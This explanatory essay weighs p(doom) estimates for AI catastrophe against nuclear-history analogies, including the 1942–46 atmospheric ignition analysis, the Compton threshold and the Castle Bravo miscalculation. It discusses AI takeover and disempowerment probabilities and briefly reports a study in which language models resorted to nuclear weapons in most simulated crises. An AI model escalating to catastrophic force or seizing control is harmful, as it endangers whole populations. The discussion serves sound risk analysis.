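# Nuclear-weapons analogies and estimates of AI catastrophe

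## What p(doom) is, and how an analogy could distort it

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The name comes from probability theory, where P(X) means the probability of an event X. AI researchers had shared such estimates among themselves for years before the wider public learned of them in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who heads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in support that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

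People who warn about AI often compare it to nuclear weapons. They cite how quickly physicists went from splitting the atom to building a bomb, the wartime fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the arms race that followed. Critics reply that such comparisons make an AI catastrophe look likelier than it is. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes nuclear war as the "template" for popular fears of technological catastrophe. *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, treats the comparison as misleading, arguing that the horrors of atomic bombs are real while many AI risks remain "vague and speculative".

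### How far the estimates spread

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, also uses a nuclear comparison, but to suggest a lower risk, calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Both remarks appear in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, which also gives Elon Musk's estimate as around 20%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives LeCun's estimate as effectively zero. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, says 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

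These people are not all answering the same question. Hubinger's figure is for the death of every human within ten years. Amodei stated no time limit, and "really, really badly" could include outcomes well short of extinction. PauseAI, a campaign group, notes in its *List of p(doom) values* that doom may also mean social collapse after a cyberattack, or the death of much of the population from a pathogen designed by AI, and warns that speakers often give no time horizon. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers considered only extinction, and remarked that a 30% chance of it within five years is not an extreme position in some circles.

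In a survey, at least, everyone answers the same question. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* collected estimates in February 2026 from 59 people attending a summit for leaders in the field. They gave their probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and all of them fell between 5% and 95%. The survey has a selection problem, which its organisers acknowledge, because people who think the danger is small seldom make a career of working on it. One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a set of ideas, given them memos arguing for those ideas, and then polled them.

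Even here, the outcomes joined by "or" can have very different probabilities. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, adding that disempowerment might not make for a bad future. Another commenter, posting as Buck, put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would lead to literal extinction within 300 years about a quarter of the time. Multiplying these gives a chance of extinction just under 9%. The same beliefs can therefore yield a p(doom) of 35% or 9%, and a reader who sees only the number cannot tell whether it refers to takeover or extinction.

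Panels with less of a stake in the answer give lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports AI experts' estimates, under two scenarios, of the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the scenario where AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. In the scenario where AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the medians were 1% and 10%. Because this threshold is far below extinction, the same experts' estimates for sudden extinction ought to be lower still.

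*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a newer project in which AI systems estimated the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

Estimates also change as people repeat them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later changes it to "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* covers an interview in which Hinton gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems take control. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, presents the same figure as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades.

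Hinton has also shortened his timeline. He told the BBC in September 2026 that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or fewer, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *“AI教父”辛顿*, 2026). If his 10% estimate is meant to cover that window, keeping it fixed while the window shrinks means he has raised his estimate of the yearly risk. Assuming a steady risk, a 10% chance over forty years works out to about 0.26% a year, while the same chance over ten years is about 1% a year, four times as much.

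Hinton acknowledges that the figure is very uncertain. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". On the BBC he called 10% "not unreasonable" and said that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, but he still thought it silly to say 1%. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the number as "not grounded on science", Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. Axios writes that at the laboratories, too, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

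When an estimate of p(doom) is a gut feeling, there is no written calculation from which to remove the nuclear comparison. The outcome can't settle whether the estimate was distorted, either. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, deals with vague predictions by defining the event precisely, setting a deadline and waiting, but Harford observes that waiting is not much use when the event is everyone's death. Anyone who claims that an analogy has distorted an estimate therefore has to show it from the reasoning behind the estimate, or from experiments on how people arrive at their numbers.

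### Reliance, effect and error

The critics' charge contains three claims: people who worry about AI rely on the nuclear analogy, relying on it changes the probability they state, and the change is larger or smaller than the evidence carried by the analogy justifies. A speaker may settle on 20% for other reasons and mention the bomb afterwards to make the point vivid, in which case the analogy hasn't affected the estimate. Or someone may learn something from nuclear history that does bear on AI and revise their estimate accordingly, which is not an error. The analogy distorts an estimate only if it causes an unjustified change, which can lower the estimate as well as raise it.

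Examples of reliance on the nuclear analogy are easy to find. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) collected further examples: Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested an AI equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

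Guterres and Altman, however, used the nuclear comparison to propose similar institutions for AI. The 2023 statement ranks priorities, and even a small chance of an enormous loss can justify a high rank. Musk did compare the two risks, but the comparison alone gives no reason to think either is likely. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, cites a survey result from Stanford University's AI Index in which 36% of AI researchers agreed at least weakly that AI could cause a disaster on the level of full-scale nuclear war within a century. Nuclear war indicates the severity of the disaster in that result, and the respondents may have had unrelated reasons for thinking such a disaster possible.

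The scholarly literature shows the same pattern at greater length. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that focus on AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz, who works on peace and conflict at Uppsala University, searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports. The searches paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and Hatz then followed up reference lists. Hatz excluded works that engaged too thinly with any nuclear case, made no recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks, or only argued for extending existing treaties to cover particular uses of AI.

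The 43 works fall into four groups. Some cover the early years of nuclear technology, including the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret and the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Others adapt Cold War strategy. Under one proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rival powers would threaten each other's AI infrastructure to deter any bid for dominance. A third group is about whether AI needs its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and mostly emphasizes how poorly software fits a system built for inspecting physical material. The rest draw lessons from nuclear power regulation on safety thresholds, liability and accident reporting.

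Hatz's central finding is that most uses of the nuclear analogy do not require AI to resemble a bomb very closely. Writers draw on the nuclear case for a vocabulary of deterrence and for examples of failures to avoid, and it makes radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. This is a fair answer to critics who think a list of differences is enough to dismiss the analogy.

The review, however, provides almost no evidence about p(doom). It included only works that use the nuclear precedent, so it cannot show what share of all writing on AI risk does so. Hatz's rules would also have excluded a paper that used nuclear history only to estimate the chance of catastrophe, without giving advice. The analogy is common among people who write about governing AI, but that does not show that anyone bases their p(doom) on it.

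Some indirect evidence suggests that other beliefs influence these estimates more than the nuclear analogy does. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, expecting that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. Those in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Field had drawn the survey's nine statements from 42 earlier interviews in which AI experts responded to the standard arguments for AI risk, and none of the nine mentions nuclear weapons. This evidence is suggestive at best. Only about a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied, and the survey can hardly rule out the analogy's influence because it did not ask about it.

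Nuclear weapons also enter p(doom) without any analogy, because AI might help to cause a nuclear war. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how an AI arms race between two nuclear states could turn military and make a first strike more likely. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) discusses a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. One of the 59 safety leaders said that most of their probability came from effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. In all these cases, nuclear weapons are part of the feared chain of events. If someone's 10% includes two percentage points for a nuclear war set off by AI, those two points do not rest on an analogy, and the charge of distortion does not apply to them.

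### How a comparison gets into a number

An analogy can legitimately change someone's p(doom) by serving as evidence. The strength of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone starts at 5%, so that of 1,000 equally likely futures, 50 end in an AI disaster and 950 do not. They then learn a fact that holds in 60% of the disaster futures and 20% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 3. The fact fits 30 of the 50 disaster futures and 190 of the 950 others. Of those 220 futures, 30 end in disaster, so the new estimate is 30/220, or about 14%.

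The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by a ratio of 3 gives 3 to 19, which is again about 14%. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate at 5%, even if the fact is striking, and a ratio of one third lowers it to 1.7%. Moving someone from 5% to the safety leaders' median of 25% would take evidence with a ratio of about 6.3, which is high for a historical parallel.

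It is a lot to ask because facts about the 1940s bear on AI only through some more general claim. One of the arguments in Hatz's review is a good example. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Ord infers that AI secrets would leak too, so that rivals would stay close behind the leader and leave it little time for safety work. Call the general claim "secrets of this kind leak". Say, with numbers invented for the purpose, that the Soviet success was three times as probable if the general claim is true as if it is false (60% against 20%), and that the claim holds in 80% of disaster futures and 50% of safe ones. The spying then has a probability of 52% given disaster and 40% given safety:

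- disaster: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52
- safety: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

With a likelihood ratio of 1.3, an estimate of 5% rises to 6.4%. A fact that is strong evidence about the general claim therefore changes the final estimate by only 1.4 percentage points. People may also count the same evidence twice. Someone who already took the Manhattan Project into account when settling on 5% should not raise the estimate on hearing about it again.

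A comparison can affect an estimate earlier, by supplying the starting probability. Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past cases they consider similar, and ask how often the event occurred in it. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its economic effects, and with fifty years of computing for its continuity. The paper also lists seven historical upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, none of which caused human extinction.

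Makrehchi derives no probability from the list, but a crude formula shows how much such an estimate depends on the choice of reference class. Laplace's rule of succession says that after *n* cases with *k* disasters, the chance of disaster in the next case is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If nuclear weapons are the only relevant precedent, one case without extinction gives 1/3. All seven upheavals give 1/9, and a class of 500 inventions, none of which caused human extinction, gives about 0.2%. The 1/3 isn't credible, since it mostly reflects how little we can learn from a single case, but the highest and lowest estimates differ more than a hundredfold without any new fact about AI.

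The choice of reference class therefore needs an argument. Makrehchi argues for the nuclear class on the grounds that failures in both fields could be catastrophic and irreversible. The main difference Makrehchi notes is that AI spreads far more easily than nuclear technology, which needs rare materials and complex facilities. That difference would make AI harder to contain. But the nuclear comparison can also be reassuring, because Makrehchi's entry on nuclear weapons records that ordinary life went on under deterrence and treaties. Putting AI in the same class as nuclear weapons therefore does not settle whether the estimate should be higher or lower.

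The third way an analogy could distort an estimate is through anchoring, which adds no information. People who have just seen a number tend to give an estimate closer to it, and experimenters can measure this effect by showing different numbers to different people. A figure from nuclear history could act as an anchor for an estimate about AI. So could the figures that circulate among AI researchers, though anchoring is harder to identify in that case. Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" in the same week that Hubinger's "more than 10%" was widely reported, but he had been saying 10% to 20% before that, and had noted with some regret that Musk said much the same. Such agreement might come from anchoring, shared evidence, or a liking for round numbers. An informed colleague's estimate is also evidence, so it is not a mistake to move some way towards it.

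A vivid image may affect an estimate much as an anchor does. CSIS points to the long run of films about catastrophe that followed the explosions of 1945. People who have seen many mushroom clouds on screen may plausibly find the end of the world easier to imagine, and so think it likelier than the arguments alone would lead them to. The ease of imagining something has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should barely change an estimate. But the estimate a person held before seeing the image may not have been sound either. Gowers admits that he avoided the subject of AI extinction for some time, partly because he worried about the moral responsibilities that taking it seriously would bring. If a picture of Hiroshima got someone like that to read the arguments, their new estimate might well be both higher and better.

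## The atmospheric ignition calculation, 1942 to 1946

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer and a small group of theoretical physicists met at the University of California, Berkeley, to work out whether an atomic bomb was possible. Such a bomb would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Edward Teller, one of the group, was already thinking about a larger weapon, in which the heat of a fission bomb would fuse nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, much as light nuclei fuse in the sun. The nuclei in air, mostly nitrogen, are also fairly light, and Teller asked whether they might fuse too. If each fusion heated the air enough to cause more, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everything on Earth.

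Hans Bethe described what followed in a 1991 interview, which Horgan (2023) reprints in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. Oppenheimer called atmospheric ignition "a terrible possibility" and went to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago arm of the bomb project. Bethe, who had worked out the main fusion reactions in the sun a few years earlier, stayed behind and calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. He found it "just incredibly unlikely". By his account, this soon convinced Teller, and also convinced Oppenheimer when he returned.

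Accounts differ on the date of that trip. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* places it in July 1943 and has Oppenheimer leaving from Los Alamos. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) has him taking the train from Berkeley in the summer of 1942, which fits Bethe's story better. If Bethe remembered correctly, the first alarm lasted about as long as the journey. But according to Wiescher and Langanke, Compton wrote in his memoir that he and Oppenheimer concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe.

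### Why the air does not burn

The fullest early version of the argument is a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed it in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They asked whether a patch of very hot air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. If so, the patch would get hotter and set off the air around it; otherwise it would cool and the reaction would die. Wherever they were unsure of a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger.

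Nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged. Two nitrogen nuclei have to collide with an energy of about 8.6 MeV to overcome this repulsion. (An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit of energy. Physicists also use it for temperature, where 1 MeV is about 11.6 billion kelvins.) Slower nuclei can sometimes pass through this energy barrier by a quantum effect called tunnelling, but the chance falls steeply as the energy drops.

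When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the most dangerous outcome is a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus (an alpha particle), with 17.7 MeV released. Teller's question was reasonable because that is twice the energy needed to push another pair over the barrier, and the reaction would sustain itself if all the energy went into the next fusion.

How fast the air gains energy also depends on how often nuclei collide and how often a collision leads to fusion. Physicists express the second as a cross-section, the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured it for nitrogen on nitrogen. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller used the full geometric size of the nuclei, which amounts to assuming that every collision energetic enough to clear the barrier causes a fusion. They also assumed that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV. The gain for each nitrogen nucleus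 is then

energy gained per second = ½ × *n* × *σ* × *v* × *Q*

Here *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (4 × 10¹⁹), *σ* is the cross-section (2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), *v* is the average speed at which the nuclei approach each other, and *Q* is 17.7 MeV. The half is there because each fusion involves two nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, or 116 billion kelvins, *v* is about 6% of the speed of light, and each nucleus gains about 1.3 MeV per microsecond.

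The hot region loses energy through its electrons. At these temperatures, electrons separate from their atoms, and fast nuclei keep transferring some of their energy to these loose electrons. An electron deflected by a nucleus emits X-rays, a process called bremsstrahlung. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so they carry their energy out of the hot region without heating it.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the "safety factor". A self-sustaining burn needs this ratio to fall below 1. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) gives a ratio of about 1,000 at 11 billion kelvins. The ratio shrinks as the air gets hotter, because more collisions have enough energy to overcome the electrical repulsion between nuclei. Once most of them do, the energy gain levels off, and the ratio never reaches 1. Its lowest value is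 about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 MeV, where each nucleus gains 1.3 MeV per microsecond but loses about 2.1.

According to a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein that Horgan reproduces, the three physicists found the factor of 1.6 a bit uncomfortably low given the uncertainties. But their calculation was deliberately pessimistic. If the true cross-section were half what they assumed, the factor would be 3.2, and later measurements found that nitrogen fuses less readily than they had supposed.

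The factor of 1.6 also applies only to air at over 100 billion kelvins, and a bomb heats the surrounding air to a few million. Heating a tiny spot to that temperature would not be enough either, because the alpha particles would escape before giving up their energy. LA-602 puts the necessary radius at about 57 metres. A sphere of air that size contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, and bringing them to 10 MeV takes about 10²⁰ joules, equal to 23,000 megatons of TNT. The first atomic bomb released about 20 kilotons, roughly a million times less. The three physicists estimated that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would heat the air in this way, so the shortfall was closer to a factor of a hundred million.

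The sun also loses energy as radiation, but it is so large and dense that the radiation takes an immensely long time to escape, and its centre stays hot. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave two reasons why a large fireball could not sustain the reaction by trapping its radiation in the same way. X-rays leaving the fireball tend to take more energy from the hot electrons they collide with, which speeds up the cooling. Filling a large volume with radiation at the required temperature would also take far more energy than the nitrogen could supply. Batzel (1975), then director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, quantified the second point in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*. Burning all the nitrogen in a volume of air, and keeping all the energy there, would bring it to less than 1.5 thousandths of an MeV, with over 99% of the energy in the radiation. That limit is about 17 million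 kelvins, which is thousands of times too cold to sustain the reaction.

The report nevertheless allowed a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning might keep itself going. Even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres, it added, might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but recommended further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

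### What the physicists knew before the test

The United States tested the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. LA-602 came thirteen months later, so it can't show by itself what the physicists knew when they went ahead. A 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, cited in other documents, may have contained an earlier form of the argument. The rest of the evidence is mostly recollection.

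In the 1991 interview, Bethe called the idea of igniting the atmosphere "absolute nonsense" and said it had been absolutely clear before the test that this would not happen. While watching Trinity, he worried only that the initiator, a part of the bomb he had helped design, might fail. Nautilus reports that David Hawkins, the project's official historian, wrote in 1947 that the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere was "assured by science and common sense".

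Teller gave a different impression much closer to the event, in a letter to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945. He wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a future hydrogen bomb igniting the air, but that the risks had been greater at the first test because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb and had a motive to make it look safe by comparison, but this is still an admission from the person who raised the problem. Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was sick of the subject and played down how much effort and lingering concern there had been in 1945. Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear war planner, argued that the scientists had been more worried than they later admitted, though Wellerstein accepts only part of that argument.

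To deem ignition impossible before the test, the physicists needed to know only that the reaction's cross-section could not be large enough to matter. Wiescher and Langanke therefore go too far when they say that nobody could have done so without measured cross-sections. Bethe (1946) explained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists why the physicists could be confident. Nuclei in air heated by a bomb have less energy than those in ordinary laboratory experiments, so the physicists did not have to extrapolate to unstudied higher energies, where new phenomena may turn up. The theory of tunnelling had also held up whenever it was tested at low energies. The main danger was a resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily, but Bethe said that even the strongest possible resonance would leave the reaction many powers of ten short of ignition.

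Bethe also had evidence from astronomy that did not depend on laboratory work. The centres of stars are about twenty times hotter than the air around a bomb, and stars contain all the elements that are common in air and water. If those elements reacted readily at such temperatures, they would have burned up in the stars long ago. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars were theoretical.

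Later checks all agreed with the original analysis. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the analysis from first principles, and Breit's group reached essentially the same conclusion. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei with an accelerator built for the purpose. At Livermore in 1975, Batzel and colleagues simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air, assuming a nitrogen cross-section five times the geometric one. In the simulation, the fusion reactions added less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy and then stopped.

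The people who had done the calculation probably had good reason by July 1945 to rule ignition out, though they did not have measured reaction rates. The project also had no procedure for making sure that everyone with a say in the decision had seen the argument. Bethe said that Compton never saw either Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, and so went on worrying. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes another participant, who complained that a document sent to Washington mentioned the danger, and that every so often someone there would notice it and send the question back down.

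Just before the Trinity test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe said Fermi did this to relieve the tension, and thought a few people might have accepted. The offer is not evidence of how likely anyone thought ignition was, because no one who bet on it could have collected. But the joke kept the idea in people's minds. The length of the flash startled James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the government's chief science administrators, and for a moment he thought that what they had joked about minutes earlier "had actually occurred".

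The mathematician Richard Hamming, who ran computing work at Los Alamos, recalled in 1998 that a man had asked him to check some arithmetic shortly before the test. It turned out to be for the probability that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming found the arithmetic correct but said he could not vouch for the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen, since nobody could have done experiments at the energies needed. The man replied that he had asked only about the arithmetic. A friend who found Hamming pacing the corridor afterwards consoled him by saying "no one will ever blame you". Hamming told this story more than fifty years after the event and gave no figure for the probability, but it shows how the calculation felt to someone who could check the arithmetic and had to trust others for the physics.

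### Three in a million

The only number that people regularly cite for the episode comes from a magazine article published in 1959, fourteen years after the test. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote up a conversation with Compton for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Buck, Compton said that the project would have stopped if calculations had put the chance of vaporising the Earth at "more than approximately three in one million". Buck added that the figure came out "slightly less", and the project went on.

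Three in a million was thus the highest probability of disaster at which Compton would have allowed the work to continue. Buck's added remark implies that someone also calculated a probability and that it fell just below this limit, but there is little evidence for this. LA-602 gives only ratios of energy lost to energy gained, with no probability of ignition, and no formula converts a safety factor of 1.6 into odds. It would also be a strange coincidence if a calculation with so many unmeasured quantities produced a result just under a limit set in advance.

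The evidence for the threshold is Buck's article. AI Impacts argues that Compton probably did set it, since he lived for three years after the article appeared and never disputed it, but many inaccurate articles go uncorrected. Nautilus points out that many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat passages from Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton.

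The figure soon lost its original meaning. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a nuclear explosion might still set the planet on fire, and said the wartime scientists had put the probability at three in a million. Bethe replied in 1976 that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Horgan also changes the number, giving Compton's odds as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure. The "Compton constant", a 2025 term for the probability of losing control of a superintelligent AI, takes its name from the episode.

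Even as a threshold, three in a million is not obviously cautious. AI Impacts multiplies it by the world population of 1945, about 2.3 billion, and gets an expected 7,000 deaths, without counting anyone born later. Compton was weighing this risk against the fear that Germany would get the bomb first, though according to Buck he also said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

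### Impossibility and confidence

Bethe's denial and Buck's number answer different questions. Whether nitrogen can burn in a self-sustaining way is a physical fact, not a matter of chance. A million repeats of the Trinity test would not have produced three ignitions, because the air would have lost energy faster than it gained it every time. But a probability can describe how sure a physicist was entitled to be of this in 1945. Similarly, 7,919 is prime, but someone who has checked it by hand may reasonably be only 99% sure, because people make mistakes in long division.

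Bethe's wording varied between very unlikely and impossible. He remembered concluding in 1942 that ignition was "incredibly unlikely". Soon after the war he told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that it "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported. The 1946 article says that bombs of the existing design were safe "by enormous margins", but concedes that some scientists might see a remote chance of an error in the underlying theory. By 1976 he called ignition "simply impossible". Physicists had by then measured the cross-sections and exploded much larger bombs, so this statement was better supported than it would have been in 1942.

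So Bethe could be right that ignition was never possible, while someone like Compton, who had not seen the calculations, could still reasonably worry. Bethe was also right to reject Dudley's use of the three-in-a-million figure, because Dudley presented a limit on acceptable risk as the result of a calculation. But the fact that nobody calculated that figure does not mean a careful person in 1945 should have put the risk at exactly zero, since there was some chance of a mistake in the argument, as there was in other weapons calculations of the period.

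### What the episode can teach about AI

The story can raise or lower a person's p(doom), depending on how it is told. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, used it in a comment on a 2026 petition about the pace of AI development. Zhao said that Manhattan Project scientists thought they might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere and ran the test anyway, and that an arms race with China could lead AI developers to take similarly excessive risks. The physicists worried about nitrogen, not oxygen. More importantly, the test went ahead after those who analyzed the danger had concluded it was not real. A reader who raises their estimate because scientists once knowingly gambled with the planet is relying on something that probably did not happen, at least among those who did the calculation.

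The fear that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere was wrong because of how nitrogen nuclei behave, which has no bearing on AI. The story is reassuring about AI only if scientists generally overestimate the dangers of their own work. AI Impacts describes two other cases that might seem to support this: biologists' fears in the 1970s that recombinant DNA would create deadly pathogens, and public fears in 1999 that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. Neither disaster happened. But if any such fear had come true on the scale of human extinction, nobody would be here to record it. Because the record can contain only false alarms, it is weak evidence of how often such alarms are false, and its likelihood ratio should be close to 1.

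The calculation is more useful as an example of what it takes to rule out a catastrophe. The physicists could reduce the question to a comparison of energy gained and energy lost. They could assume the worst about whatever they had not measured, because the size of a nucleus, its geometric cross-section, set a limit. Experiments had also tested the theory they relied on at energies near the ones that mattered. AI Impacts notes that AI researchers have no agreed method of calculating the risk of extinction, and no theory of intelligence with foundations as strong as those of nuclear physics. There is also no comparable known limit on how capable or hostile an AI system might be.

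The biologists of the 1970s are a closer parallel on this point. They too lacked the theory to settle the question, so they paused some experiments, met to discuss the danger, and then allowed most of the work to resume under strict rules. Paul Berg, who had led the call for a pause, said in 2007 that they had overestimated the risks but had been sensible to be cautious, since they had no data.

The lack of an LA-602 for AI does not show that the danger is large. Most new technologies have never had a proof that they cannot destroy the world, and nearly everyone who gives a p(doom) already knows that AI has none, so the contrast with the physicists should not raise their estimates further. But the comparison does weaken the case for citing the false alarm of 1942 as the reason to put the risk from AI at practically zero. Bethe's confidence came from a calculation, and equal confidence about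 AI requires an argument of comparable strength.

A proof that ruled out one route to an AI catastrophe would remove only that route's share of a p(doom) estimate. LA-602 similarly dealt with an accident of physics, not with the danger that governments would use the bombs on purpose. Bethe ended the 1946 article by calling the danger of a future atomic war "immeasurably greater" than the chance that the physicists had got their theory wrong.

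## The Castle Bravo test and the chance that a calculation is wrong

The physicists who ruled out atmospheric ignition were right, but later bomb designers got an important calculation badly wrong. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States set off a hydrogen bomb on an artificial islet at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected about 6 megatons, but it released 15, and it remains the largest American nuclear explosion.

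Within hours, radioactive dust was falling on inhabited islands more than 100 miles away. *Castle Bravo*, an official history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), reports that about 665 islanders received excessive doses. The dust also fell on a Japanese fishing boat outside the zone that the US Navy had closed to shipping. It contaminated all 23 crew members, one of whom died that September of a liver ailment that the radiation may have made worse, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

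### Two separate errors

The usual explanation for the high yield is that the lithium in the bomb's fuel produced more tritium than expected. The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the rarer natural form of lithium, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses very readily with deuterium. Most of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-7, which the designers supposedly expected to do almost nothing. But very fast neutrons can also break lithium-7 into helium and tritium, so the bomb made extra fuel as it exploded. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Castle* gives this account, as do many histories of the hydrogen bomb.

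Lithium-7 probably does not explain why Castle Bravo's yield was much larger than predicted, although it is the usual explanation. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, agree that Los Alamos knew little about lithium-7 at the time. The best figure for how readily it produces tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But modern Los Alamos codes show that lithium-7 added little to Bravo's yield, and colleagues at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other flaw in the calculations, perhaps in how they described materials under extreme pressure, and say the real reason may never be fully understood.

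The excess yield was also not the main cause of the harm. Kunkle and Ristvet cite a telegram of 18 February 1954 in which the designers gave a maximum possible yield for safety planning, and the actual yield of 15 megatons did not exceed it. They add that the fallout would have reached the islands even at the expected yield, since the size of a mushroom cloud does not depend strongly on the size of the explosion.

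The more harmful error was in the fallout forecast, which drew heavily on one earlier test, Ivy Mike. That test released 10.4 megatons in 1952, but monitors could account for only about 5% of its debris. Many planners concluded that the rest had stayed trapped in the stratosphere. The Bravo forecasters therefore modelled the fallout source as a column 15 miles wide that stopped where the stratosphere began. But the head of Bravo's cloud, which was inside the stratosphere, spread to about 100 miles across, and heavy particles fell from it quickly.

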